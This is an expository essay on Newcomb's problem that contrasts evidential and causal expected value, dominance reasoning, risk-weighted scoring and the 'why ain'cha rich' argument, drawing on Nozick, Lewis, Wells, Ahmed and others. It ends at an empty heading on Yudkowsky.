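# Highest Expected Value or the Correct Decision: What to Aim at in Newcomb's Problem

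## Newcomb's problem and two ways to calculate expected value

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choice is rational for a person with given beliefs and aims. Someone can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. Philosophers have argued about which is right for more than fifty years. Both main camps hold that a rational person maximises expected value, which is roughly the average payoff of an option, but they calculate it differently and so reach opposite conclusions in this case.

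William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Five years later, Gardner printed Nozick's own retelling of the puzzle in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column.

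In Nozick's story you face a Being in whose predictions you have enormous confidence. It has already correctly predicted many of your choices, and many other people's choices in this same situation. Nozick suggests imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. One box contains $1,000. The Being predicts your choice, then either puts $1,000,000 in a second box or leaves it empty, and you choose after that. You know all this, and the Being knows that you know it. The Being also leaves the second box empty if it predicts that you will let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide.

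Nozick put no percentage on the Being's accuracy. Later writers often suppose 90%, simply to have something to calculate with, and they usually make the $1,000 box transparent. The payoffs are these:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem can also be told without boxes. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. On the previous Friday, the psychologist predicted whether you would take it, and deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if the prediction was that you would refuse, and nothing otherwise. Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing and accepting it to two-boxing, and the payoffs are the same as before. Greene thinks this version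 shows very well that refusing the bill has no effect on the bank balance. Joyce adapted it from Howard Sobel, who thought the story with boxes invites confusions that make one-boxing look more attractive.

People disagree about the original problem. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation was possible.

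### Credence, utility and an ordinary bet

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. Utility is a number that measures how much the person values an outcome. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells makes the usual simplifying assumption that utility is linear in dollars. Each extra dollar is then worth as much as the one before, so dollar amounts can stand in for utilities.

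Wells also describes a bet with nothing strange about it. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and someone tossed a fair coin to settle which. You can have the box for free, or you can pay $3,000 for the very same box. Your credence in the cheque is 0.5 and so is your credence in the invoice. To get the expected value of an option, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add the results:

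- Taking the box for free: 0.5 × $6,000 + 0.5 × (−$4,000) = $1,000.
- Paying for the box: 0.5 × $3,000 + 0.5 × (−$7,000) = −$2,000.

Paying is obviously silly, and the arithmetic gives the same answer. We can also use it for choices where common sense doesn't help. Armendt (1986) calls it "an old and familiar idea" that a rational agent with only human knowledge of the future should choose the action with the highest expected value.

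In the coin bet, your credence in the cheque is 0.5 whether you pay or not, so it is clear which probability to use. Many everyday choices are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass.

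A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. With those probabilities, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

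So the probabilities in the calculation have to reflect the option she is considering. But her studying could bear on her passing in two ways, by helping her pass or by being a sign that she is the sort of student who passes. In ordinary life, the two usually occur together.

### The two formulas

To distinguish them, it helps to describe the possibilities in terms of what causes what. Wells uses "circumstance" to mean a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. David Lewis, who introduced the idea in 1981, called it a "dependency hypothesis". The student's circumstance might be that she would pass whether or not she studied, that she would pass only if she studied, or that she would fail either way. "She passes" is not a circumstance, because whether she passes may depend on whether she studies. She has no control over which circumstance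 she is in.

In Newcomb's problem, your choice has no effect on what is in the box, so there are only two circumstances to consider, one where the million is there and one where it isn't.

Write A for an option, K for a circumstance, and u(A and K) for the utility of choosing A in circumstance K. The sign Σ means "add up over all the circumstances". The two kinds of expected value are then:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A and K)

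U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

V and U differ only in the probability they use. P(K) is your credence that K is the circumstance you are in. P(K | A) is your conditional credence in K on the supposition that you choose A, which is your credence in K and A together divided by your credence in A. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational option is the one with the highest evidential expected value, V. According to causal decision theory (CDT), it is the one with the highest causal expected value, U.

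The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two quantities in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, V measures an option's value as news, and U measures how effectively it achieves your goals. An option has a high V if you would be glad to learn that you were going to choose it.

The two formulas give the same results for the student. Suppose her credence is 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. Suppose also that her choice whether to study is no evidence about which of these is true. Then P(K | A) equals P(K) throughout, and both formulas give 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before. EDT and CDT can differ only when a choice is evidence about a circumstance that it does nothing to bring about, as it is in Newcomb's problem.

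Take a predictor who is 90% reliable, whichever choice you make. On the supposition that you one-box, your credence that the million is there is 0.9. On the supposition that you two-box, it is 0.1. Evidential expected value comes out as follows:

- V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

One-boxing is ahead by $799,000. For causal expected value you need a single credence that the million is in the box, used for both options. Call it m:

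- U(one-boxing) = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0 = $1,000,000 × m.
- U(two-boxing) = m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × m + $1,000.

The expected value of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the value of m, which affects only the totals. If you are practically certain that you will two-box, m is about 0.1, so one-boxing has an expected value of about $100,000 and two-boxing about $101,000. If you are practically certain that you will one-box, m is about 0.9, and the values are about $900,000 and $901,000.

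In his short 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the split between one-boxers and two-boxers to two kinds of "if". One-boxers reason that if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. Two-boxers, including Lewis, reason that if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both. Someone can accept both sentences, so the dispute is about which should guide the choice.

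### How reliable the predictor has to be

EDT would favour one-boxing even with a predictor much less reliable than 90 per cent. Let r be the predictor's reliability, again the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then V(one-boxing) is $1,000,000 × r. V(two-boxing) is (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. One-boxing has the higher V when $2,000,000 × r is greater than $1,001,000, which means r is greater than 0.5005.

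| Reliability | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |

If the probabilities are conditional on the choice, one-boxing has the higher expected value even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Many of the *Scientific American* readers worked out the same cutoff themselves and, according to Nozick, thought it solved the problem.

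Lewis states a more general condition, on which one-boxing has the higher V when your credence in the million, supposing that you one-box, exceeds your credence in the million, supposing that you two-box, by more than 0.001. A predictor can be reliable in the sense of having a good overall record without meeting this condition. For example, a predictor who expected everybody to one-box would have been right about 89 of the 126 readers who picked a side, or 71%. But this predictor would fill the box for everyone. If you knew this, you would be sure of the million on either supposition, and you should take the extra $1,000 according to both EDT and CDT.

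The figure of 50.05% also depends on treating utility as linear in dollars. If a million dollars is worth only about twice as much to someone as a thousand, the cutoff rises to roughly 67%. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested in a letter to the magazine that one-boxers and two-boxers differ in how they value money. Nozick answered that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, and those choices are how we measure how much someone values money. Besides, as long as more money is better than less, one-boxing never has the higher U, however someone values money.

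### Dominance

Two-boxers can argue for their choice without using probabilities. One option dominates another if it pays more in every possible circumstance. If the million is in the box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, so it dominates one-boxing, and two-boxers conclude that you should take both boxes even without knowing whether the million is there.

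The student who would not study also gave a dominance argument, and it was a bad one, so the dominance principle must be restricted in some way. Everyone agrees that the possibilities across the top of the table have to be independent of the options down the side, but not on what kind of independence is required. Causal decision theorists require causal independence, meaning that your choice has no influence on which possibility is actual. Newcomb's table meets this condition, but the student's does not. Evidential decision theorists require evidential independence, meaning that your choice gives you no information about which possibility is actual. Newcomb's table is far from meeting this condition, since your credence that the million is there is 0.9 supposing you take one box and 0.1 supposing you take both. So evidential decision theorists reject the dominance argument here, but accept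 it in cases like the coin-toss box.

They can also offer a table that passes their own test. Nozick drew it up by asking whether the predictor is right:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is 90% reliable either way, your choice tells you nothing about whether the prediction is correct. Neither option dominates, and weighting the columns by 0.9 and 0.1 again gives $900,000 and $101,000. A causal decision theorist will object to these columns because the prediction is already made, so whether it turns out correct depends on what you do next. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

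Nozick formulated the evidential restriction on dominance in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he is S's son and will die in his thirties, so he becomes a ballplayer. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. But Nozick did not think the example settled Newcomb's problem. He warned that whatever makes this case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

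In one of the letters, Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, tried to reconcile the two positions by suggesting that the one-boxer "maximizes expectation" and the two-boxer "maximizes correct decision". Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this "leaves unexplained why the correct decision is not the one that maximizes expectation".

Should someone facing Newcomb's problem aim for the highest expected value or the correct decision? On the first approach, you calculate the expected value of each option and choose the option with the higher value. On the second, you find out which decision is correct before calculating, because any expected value you calculate already presupposes an answer.

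## Why "maximise expected value" does not settle the choice

Someone who aims for the highest expected value in Newcomb's problem still has to say which kind of expected value they mean. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected value, and two-boxing has the higher causal expected value. Both camps already follow the advice to maximise expected value, so it gives no reason to side with one over the other.

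V and U are both expected values of the same quantity, in the ordinary mathematical sense. Spencer and Wells explain this in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, where they call the quantity an option's actual value and define it as the value of the outcome that would result if you chose that option. The actual value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 if the million is there and $0 if it isn't. You don't know which, so you have to estimate it. V is your estimate of an option's actual value on the supposition that you choose it, and U is your estimate without that supposition. For someone practically certain that she will two-box, the estimate for one-boxing is $900,000 with the supposition and about $100,000 without it.

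Standard definitions don't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* weights the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act "will lead to that outcome". "Lead to" sounds causal, but an evidential decision theorist can take it to mean the probability of the outcome given the act.

### Expected value as the average return

People who appeal to expected value in Newcomb's problem often mean the average return to those who choose an option. Imagine 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and a predictor who predicts 90% of each group correctly. Of the one-boxers, 900 get $1,000,000 and 100 get nothing, an average of $900,000. Of the two-boxers, 900 get $1,000 and 100 get $1,001,000, an average of $101,000. These averages are the evidential expected values calculated earlier. If "expected value" means this average, "maximise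 expected value" is EDT's rule.

A forum post, *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, is a typical example. The writer, a confident one-boxer, sets up "an expected value formula" in which P is the chance that the predictor guessed your choice correctly, and uses the same P for both options. The probability of the million is then P if you take one box and 1 − P if you take two, so the formula is the one for V. The writer dismisses the dominance argument on the grounds that two-boxing is a bet that the predictor got it wrong. A causal decision theorist would deny that she is making that bet, since she gains the extra $1,000 whatever the prediction was.

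Wells sets out the one-boxer's reasoning as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- (A1) In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher expected return than two-boxing.
- (A2) An option is rational if and only if no other option has a higher expected return.
- (A3) So in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the only rational option.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the arithmetic above shows that A1 is true. Wells points out that the expected return on an option is the same thing as its evidential expected value, so A2 claims that an option is rational if and only if it maximises evidential expected value. Causal decision theorists deny this, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. A2 looks harmless because almost every decision theorist accepts something that sounds like it.

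Reading "expected return" differently does not seem to rescue the one-boxer's argument. If it means causal expected value, the causal decision theorist will accept A2, but A1 is false. If it means expected value of some unspecified kind, both sides can accept A2, but nobody has yet shown that A1 is true. The argument seems to work only if we read the phrase narrowly in A1 and loosely in A2.

The causal figures can also be described as averages, taken over people whose boxes stay as they were. Of the 1,000 two-boxers, 100 had a million dollars in the opaque box. If all 1,000 had left the transparent box behind, they would have averaged $100,000 instead of $101,000. Of the 1,000 one-boxers, 900 had the million, and if all 1,000 had taken both boxes, they would have averaged $901,000 instead of $900,000. The evidential decision theorist compares one-boxers with two-boxers, while the causal decision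 theorist compares what a group got with what the same people would have got by choosing differently. So the causal theorist can also say that she cares about average returns.

Wells thinks one-boxers do better to treat their greater riches as evidence that EDT is correct than to build them into the meaning of "expected return". That is a different argument, and showing that A2 begs the question does not refute it.

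### Two kinds of expected utility

The ambiguity appears in the title of Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which they had circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper in January 1976. A blog post, *An argument against some causal decision theories*, gives their definition of the causal kind. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all possible states of the world, of the probability that the state would obtain if you chose the option multiplied by the utility of choosing the option in that state. Lewis's version, which uses circumstances instead of "would", gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem because the money is already in place, so the million would be there if you one-boxed if and only if it is there now.

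Gibbard and Harper need a "would" that holds the past fixed, but the word is not always used that way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. If he had got up at 6am instead of 8am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm instead of midnight. This sounds true, even though it reasons from a change in the morning to a change the night before. Someone could likewise reason that if they took only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there. On that reading of "would", Gibbard and Harper's formula would favour one-boxing. The paper defends one-boxing but lets them stipulate the meaning they need. A one-boxer can accept this because stipulating what U is leaves open whether a rational person maximises it.

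Once we have two kinds of expected utility, it is a mistake to list expected-value maximisation as a third option beside EDT and CDT. The mistake is easy to make because of how people introduce the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick presented a conflict between dominance and expected-utility maximisation, which was a natural description in 1969, before anyone had separated the two quantities. But *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still describes a conflict between "the principle of dominance" and "the principle of expected-utility maximization", and then says that causal and evidential agents reach different conclusions. A newcomer could easily conclude that there are three camps.

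The two candidate theories, EDT and CDT, both maximise an expected value. It is therefore a mistake to object that people should follow the correct decision theory instead of maximising expected value. If the correct theory is EDT or CDT, anyone who follows it is doing both. Weiss made the same mistake in a letter to *Scientific American* by crediting only one-boxers with maximising expectation. Two-boxers also maximise an expectation, using different probabilities, so "maximise expected value" is incomplete unless it specifies which probabilities to use.

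### Other ways to score a gamble

Even after you settle which probabilities to use, you still need a rule for combining them with the possible payoffs into a single score. Maximising expected value uses the probability-weighted average, but there are other rules.

Another is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of one-boxing is $0 and the worst outcome of two-boxing is $1,000, so a follower of maximin takes both boxes. She uses no probabilities, so she never has to choose between evidential and causal ones.

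Maximin would be a poor reason to two-box. If you may refuse the free box from earlier, which contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, a follower of maximin refuses it because the invoice is the worst that could happen, even if the cheque is 99.9% likely. Maximin also doesn't avoid the dispute entirely. If the predictor is infallible, an evidential decision theorist can say that $0 is no longer a possible outcome of one-boxing, so the comparison is between a sure million and a sure thousand. A causal decision theorist will still count $0 as possible, since for all you know the opaque box is empty.

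Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lies between averaging and maximin. The value of an option with two possible outcomes is the value of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference between them. Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a "risk function" that represents how much weight you give to chances of doing better. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 90% chance of something better gets a weight of only 0.81.

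With that function and evidential probabilities, one-boxing scores 0.81 × $1,000,000 = $810,000, and two-boxing scores $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. It takes extreme caution to change the evidential answer. For example, if r(p) is p to the power of 100, one-boxing scores about $27 and two-boxing about $1,000. With causal probabilities, the chance of the million is m for both options, so one-boxing scores $1,000,000 × m² and two-boxing scores exactly $1,000 more. Two-boxing keeps that $1,000 lead whatever the risk function is.

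| Scoring rule (90% reliable predictor) | Evidential probabilities | Causal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, r(p) = p | One-box | Two-box |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | One-box | Two-box |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ | Two-box | Two-box |
| Maximin | Two-box | Two-box |

One question is which probabilities to use, and another is how to score a gamble once you have them. "Maximise expected value" answers the second. In a single choice you can combine any answer to one with any answer to the other, but over a series of choices some combinations cause trouble. For example, a person who rescores her options by a risk-weighted rule each time she learns something may abandon a plan that she preferred at the start. Nearly everyone who argues about Newcomb's problem scores gambles by expected value, but they still disagree about what to choose because they disagree about which probabilities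 to use.

### Does the causal figure beg the question too?

A one-boxer may well feel hard done by at this point. If A2 assumes EDT, doesn't every calculation of U assume CDT?

This complaint is entirely fair against one kind of argument. A two-boxer begs the question exactly as A2 did if she argues that you should take both boxes because two-boxing has the higher causal expected value and an option is rational if and only if it maximises causal expected value. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, agree that neither rule can settle the debate, since one-boxers typically reject the causal rule and two-boxers typically reject the evidential one. They also mention two exceptions. Ellery Eells argued that maximising evidential expected value leads to two-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that maximising causal expected value leads to one-boxing.

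But a two-boxer can argue from dominance without mentioning U. Evidential decision theorists reject her version of the dominance principle, so it isn't neutral between the two theories. Still, unlike a formula, it has some appeal to people who have never heard of either theory.

Spencer and Wells don't want to rely on that principle either, because they think it is false. They also don't think it is always rational to maximise U. One of their examples is a firefighter who works out the causal expected value of entering a building by each of its three doors, writes the results on a card and loses it. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the other two scored 10 and the other 0, but not which was which. People will die if she stops to recalculate. The right-hand door in fact scored 10. Spencer and Wells say that she ought to take the middle door, which seems obviously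 correct. So even someone who has chosen between V and U may have good reason not to pick the option with the highest value.

The paper bases its own case for two-boxing on actual value and on what can guide the agent. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know the actual value of either option, but you know that two-boxing's is $1,000 higher. V is an estimate of actual value, so a one-boxer has to explain why they prefer the option they know has less actual value.

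Someone practically certain that she will two-box puts the causal expected value of one-boxing at about $100,000. If she then one-boxed, she would expect about $900,000 before opening the box. One-boxers can therefore ask why she should compare options by a figure that she would reject as soon as she chose that option. A causal decision theorist will answer that she would reject it only because her choice had given her evidence about what was in the box, and that the choice put no money there.

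One-boxers can also point out that Spencer and Wells define actual value with the "would" that holds the past fixed. A one-boxer can accept that two-boxing has the higher actual value in this sense but deny that this sense should guide her. This is a version of Lewis's point about the two kinds of "if". The two sides are symmetric if we consider only their numbers, but each has reasons for using its number, and we should compare those reasons.

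### Does the dispute vanish once the problem is fully specified?

Some people suspect that both sides are right about different problems. Wolpert and Benford (2010) try to prove this in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* Benford, who had published papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

Wolpert and Benford start from two uncertain things, your choice and the prediction. You can build their joint probability from the probability of each choice and the probability of each prediction given that choice, or from the probability of each prediction and the probability of each choice given that prediction. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Wolpert and Benford ask who controls which part.

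Their one-boxer, "Fearful", thinks you control the probability of your choice and the predictor controls how the prediction depends on it. If the predictor makes the prediction match your choice, your best option is to one-box for $1,000,000. Their two-boxer, "Realist", thinks the predictor controls the probability of each prediction and you control the probability of your choice whatever the prediction was. In that game, your best option is to two-box.

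You can't play both games at once, because if you can two-box with probability ¾ whatever the prediction was, the predictor can't guarantee that its prediction will match your choice. Wolpert and Benford show that the games are also incompatible when the predictor is less accurate. They conclude that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which of the two games is being played, that each game has a straightforward answer, and that dominance and expected utility never really conflict.

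This would be a neat solution, but a two-boxer doesn't have to be Realist. Suppose that half of all participants one-box and that the predictor is right about 90% of each group. Then the probabilities are:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Two-boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The case is consistent and fully specified. For someone who takes herself to be a typical participant, the probability of the million is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 given that she one-boxes and 0.1 given that she two-boxes. An evidential decision theorist uses these conditional probabilities and gets an expected value of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A causal decision theorist uses the unconditional probability, 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and gets $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. They agree on every entry in the table and on when the predictor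 filled the box, but disagree about what to do.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, similarly replies to Wolpert and Benford that Realist's game makes the prediction and the choice probabilistically independent, which removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. The prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. Wolpert and Benford are right that a table of probabilities doesn't show what you control. But they also claim not to need any notion of causality, and their talk of what each player can "set" and cannot "affect" looks very much like an appeal to causality.

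### Two models from 2026

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, specifies the problem in far more detail than usual, with thirteen conditions. The most demanding is that nothing you know about yourself should change your probability that the prediction is correct, given your choice. He uses a vignette from three philosophers to show how a story can fail this condition. An oracle called Cassandra has asked a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Her fellow students in the audience scoff at anyone who takes one box, so she can work out that Cassandra expected her to take two. She therefore knows before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. On either theory she should then take both boxes, and the story isn't a Newcomb problem.

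Neal argues that a predictor could do moderately well today by sorting people into categories and using statistics about what people in each category tend to choose. Moderate success is enough to make EDT and CDT conflict, since they do so once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. He holds that you should take both boxes in these realistic cases.

He thinks near-perfect prediction is different, because a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind has experiences like yours, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. Suppose you give each possibility a credence of one half and care about what the real participant gets in either case. One-boxing causes the million to go into the box if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are the real participant. It therefore causes an average gain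 of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, it may be best to choose at random.

Neal concludes that CDT is correct throughout. His details bring the two theories into agreement in the simulation case. In the realistic cases the theories still disagree, and he relies on readers to find two-boxing clearly right once they picture the situation. But a committed evidential decision theorist can picture the same situation and calculate V as before.

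In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory performs better, and complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what performing well means. V and U can't be the measure, because they rank acts, not theories, and a fair comparison needs one measure for all theories. He therefore imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a given theory, perhaps through education, and asks what the average payoff would be.

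In his model, a person's decision theory affects her choice and may also affect the prediction, but the choice itself does not affect the prediction. He assumes that people have accurate beliefs about the probabilities their theory tells them to use, and that the predictor is good enough for followers of EDT to one-box. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. With the usual sums of money, switching from CDT to EDT costs each person the $1,000 in the transparent box and brings in $1,000,000 × Δ on average. CDT comes out ahead if Δ is less than 0.001, and EDT does if it is more.

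If the predictor uses age, sex and schooling, which a new decision theory wouldn't alter, Δ is zero and the population is $1,000 per person better off with CDT. If the predictor uses eye movements or brain activity that a new theory would alter, Δ could be close to 1, which would make the population nearly $1 million per person better off with EDT. Sjölander adds that a theory on which people two-box with some intermediate probability might do better than both.

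A predictor might simulate nobody and instead read traits that training in decision theory would change. Sjölander's measure then implies that the policy-maker should teach EDT, while Neal's reasoning implies that a participant who has had that training and now faces the boxes should still take both. These conclusions are compatible because the policy-maker acts before the predictor fills the box and the participant acts afterwards.

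## The case for aiming at the highest average payoff

Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. According to Lewis, one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers like him by asking "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the argument behind the taunt still goes by that name. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed, one of its main defenders, thinks it is probably the most popular argument for one-boxing (*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, 2019).

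On this view, you should choose the option whose takers do best on average. Both sides agree that one-boxers get more money on average. Supporters of the view do better to infer from this that one-boxing is the better advice than to define rational choice as taking the option with the highest average payoff.

### Ahmed and Price's argument

Ahmed and Huw Price published their version in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates it in four steps, which come to this:

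1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Anybody can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT tells everyone who faces Newcomb's problem to take the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what CDT forbids, since everyone knows that doing so pays better on average.

If the predictor is 90% reliable, the first step is only to compare one-boxing's average payoff of $900,000 with two-boxing's $101,000. The second matters because people who choose well sometimes do badly. Someone who turns down a lottery ticket may later learn that it won, and nobody would call her irrational, because she had no way of knowing. A two-boxer can't make that excuse, because she can work out before she chooses that people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. Lewis admitted this on behalf of two-boxers, writing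 that they "did not plead surprise".

A causal decision theorist can accept all four steps, as long as "does better" means only that one-boxers get more on average, but she will deny that this makes two-boxing irrational. Weatherson also rejects that inference, because he thinks the same reasoning would sometimes count against EDT. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed disputes an earlier example of that kind.

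Ahmed defended the last move in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the main passage, which Schwarz (2021) quotes in a blog post about the book, Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best given the situation the chooser is in, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that we should care how things would be if we acted otherwise. He contrasts this intuition with "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who pay attention to such things consistently do worse than people who ignore them. Schwarz points out that this evidence comes from imaginary repetitions of the game, but that hardly matters to the first step, because anyone who accepts the description of the predictor has to accept that one-boxers get more.

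The book also has a case with no predictor in it, which Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes. Alice is confident that the past causes her choices and that she is free all the same. She has to take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet:

| | Past causes her to take the second bet | Past doesn't |
|---|---|---|
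| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

The first bet is $9 better in either column, so CDT recommends it. But if Alice is right about the past, everyone who takes the first bet loses $1 and everyone who takes the second wins $1. Ahmed thinks it is intuitively clear that she should take the second. Two-boxers often complain that Newcomb's predictor has rigged the game against them, but this case has no predictor. They can still say that if Alice takes the first bet and loses $1, she would have lost $10 by taking the second.

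### Why someone choosing once should care about averages

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica argues that a long-run average matters even to someone who will choose only once. If an option is rational once, she says, it is rational every time you face the same choice. So we can imagine choosing repeatedly until luck evens out and we are practically certain how each option would turn out.

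In a single game with a 90% reliable predictor, Chloe has a 19% chance of leaving with more money than Erica, if the predictor's mistakes about the two of them are unrelated. After 1,000 games, each woman's average is more than 99% likely to be within $30,000 of its expected value, so Chloe has practically no chance of finishing ahead.

Wells imagines a one-boxer called Eva and a two-boxer called Casey playing once a month. A causal decision theorist who expected more games might take one box now to influence later predictions, which would change the problem. Wells therefore stipulates that both players always believe the game is a one-off and forget it afterwards.

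Erica also compares only people who face the same choice. Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica saw that one of hers was empty. Another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars in one of his, took only that box and left the $1,000 in the other. He went home richer than Erica, although both women agree that he chose badly. Erica replies that she and Fred didn't face the same choice, because they had different evidence. She thinks two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

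Requiring people to have the same credences before we compare their winnings deals with Fred, but it may also rule out comparing Erica's winnings with Chloe's. Weatherson observes that in Newcomb's problem itself, someone who knows she follows EDT expects a full box, while someone who knows she follows CDT expects an empty one. Erica could reply that only her and Chloe's conditional credences need to match, and they do, since both women think the predictor equally reliable. A causal decision theorist will want to know why conditional credences are the ones that matter. Gallow sympathizes with Chloe, who ends up connecting rationality with how much wealth people create, not with how much they have.

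### Riches as evidence

Wells offers one-boxers an argument that doesn't depend on a definition of rationality. It is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she infers an illness from its symptoms:

- (B1) In Newcomb's problem, EDT's followers are on average richer than CDT's.
- (B2) The best explanation is that EDT advises them rationally and CDT advises them irrationally.
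- (B3) So in Newcomb's problem, EDT's advice is rational and CDT's is irrational.

The earlier argument from expected returns was circular because one of its premises, A2, was EDT itself. B1 is only about money, and causal decision theorists accept it too. B2 is contentious, but it isn't the claim that whatever maximises evidential expected value is rational. You could accept B2 and still think that rational people sometimes end up poorer than irrational ones, when something else explains the difference. So a causal decision theorist who rejects B2 needs a better explanation of why one-boxers are richer, and can't just object that her opponent has assumed EDT.

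We accept this kind of inference elsewhere. Wells imagines two men who face the choice about the coin-toss box every month. Watson takes it for free and steadily gets richer, while Dudley pays $3,000 for it and gets poorer. The best explanation of Dudley's poverty is that he chooses badly, and Wells accepts this. But Wells thinks B2 is false, because one-boxers get better opportunities than two-boxers.

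### Yudkowsky on winning

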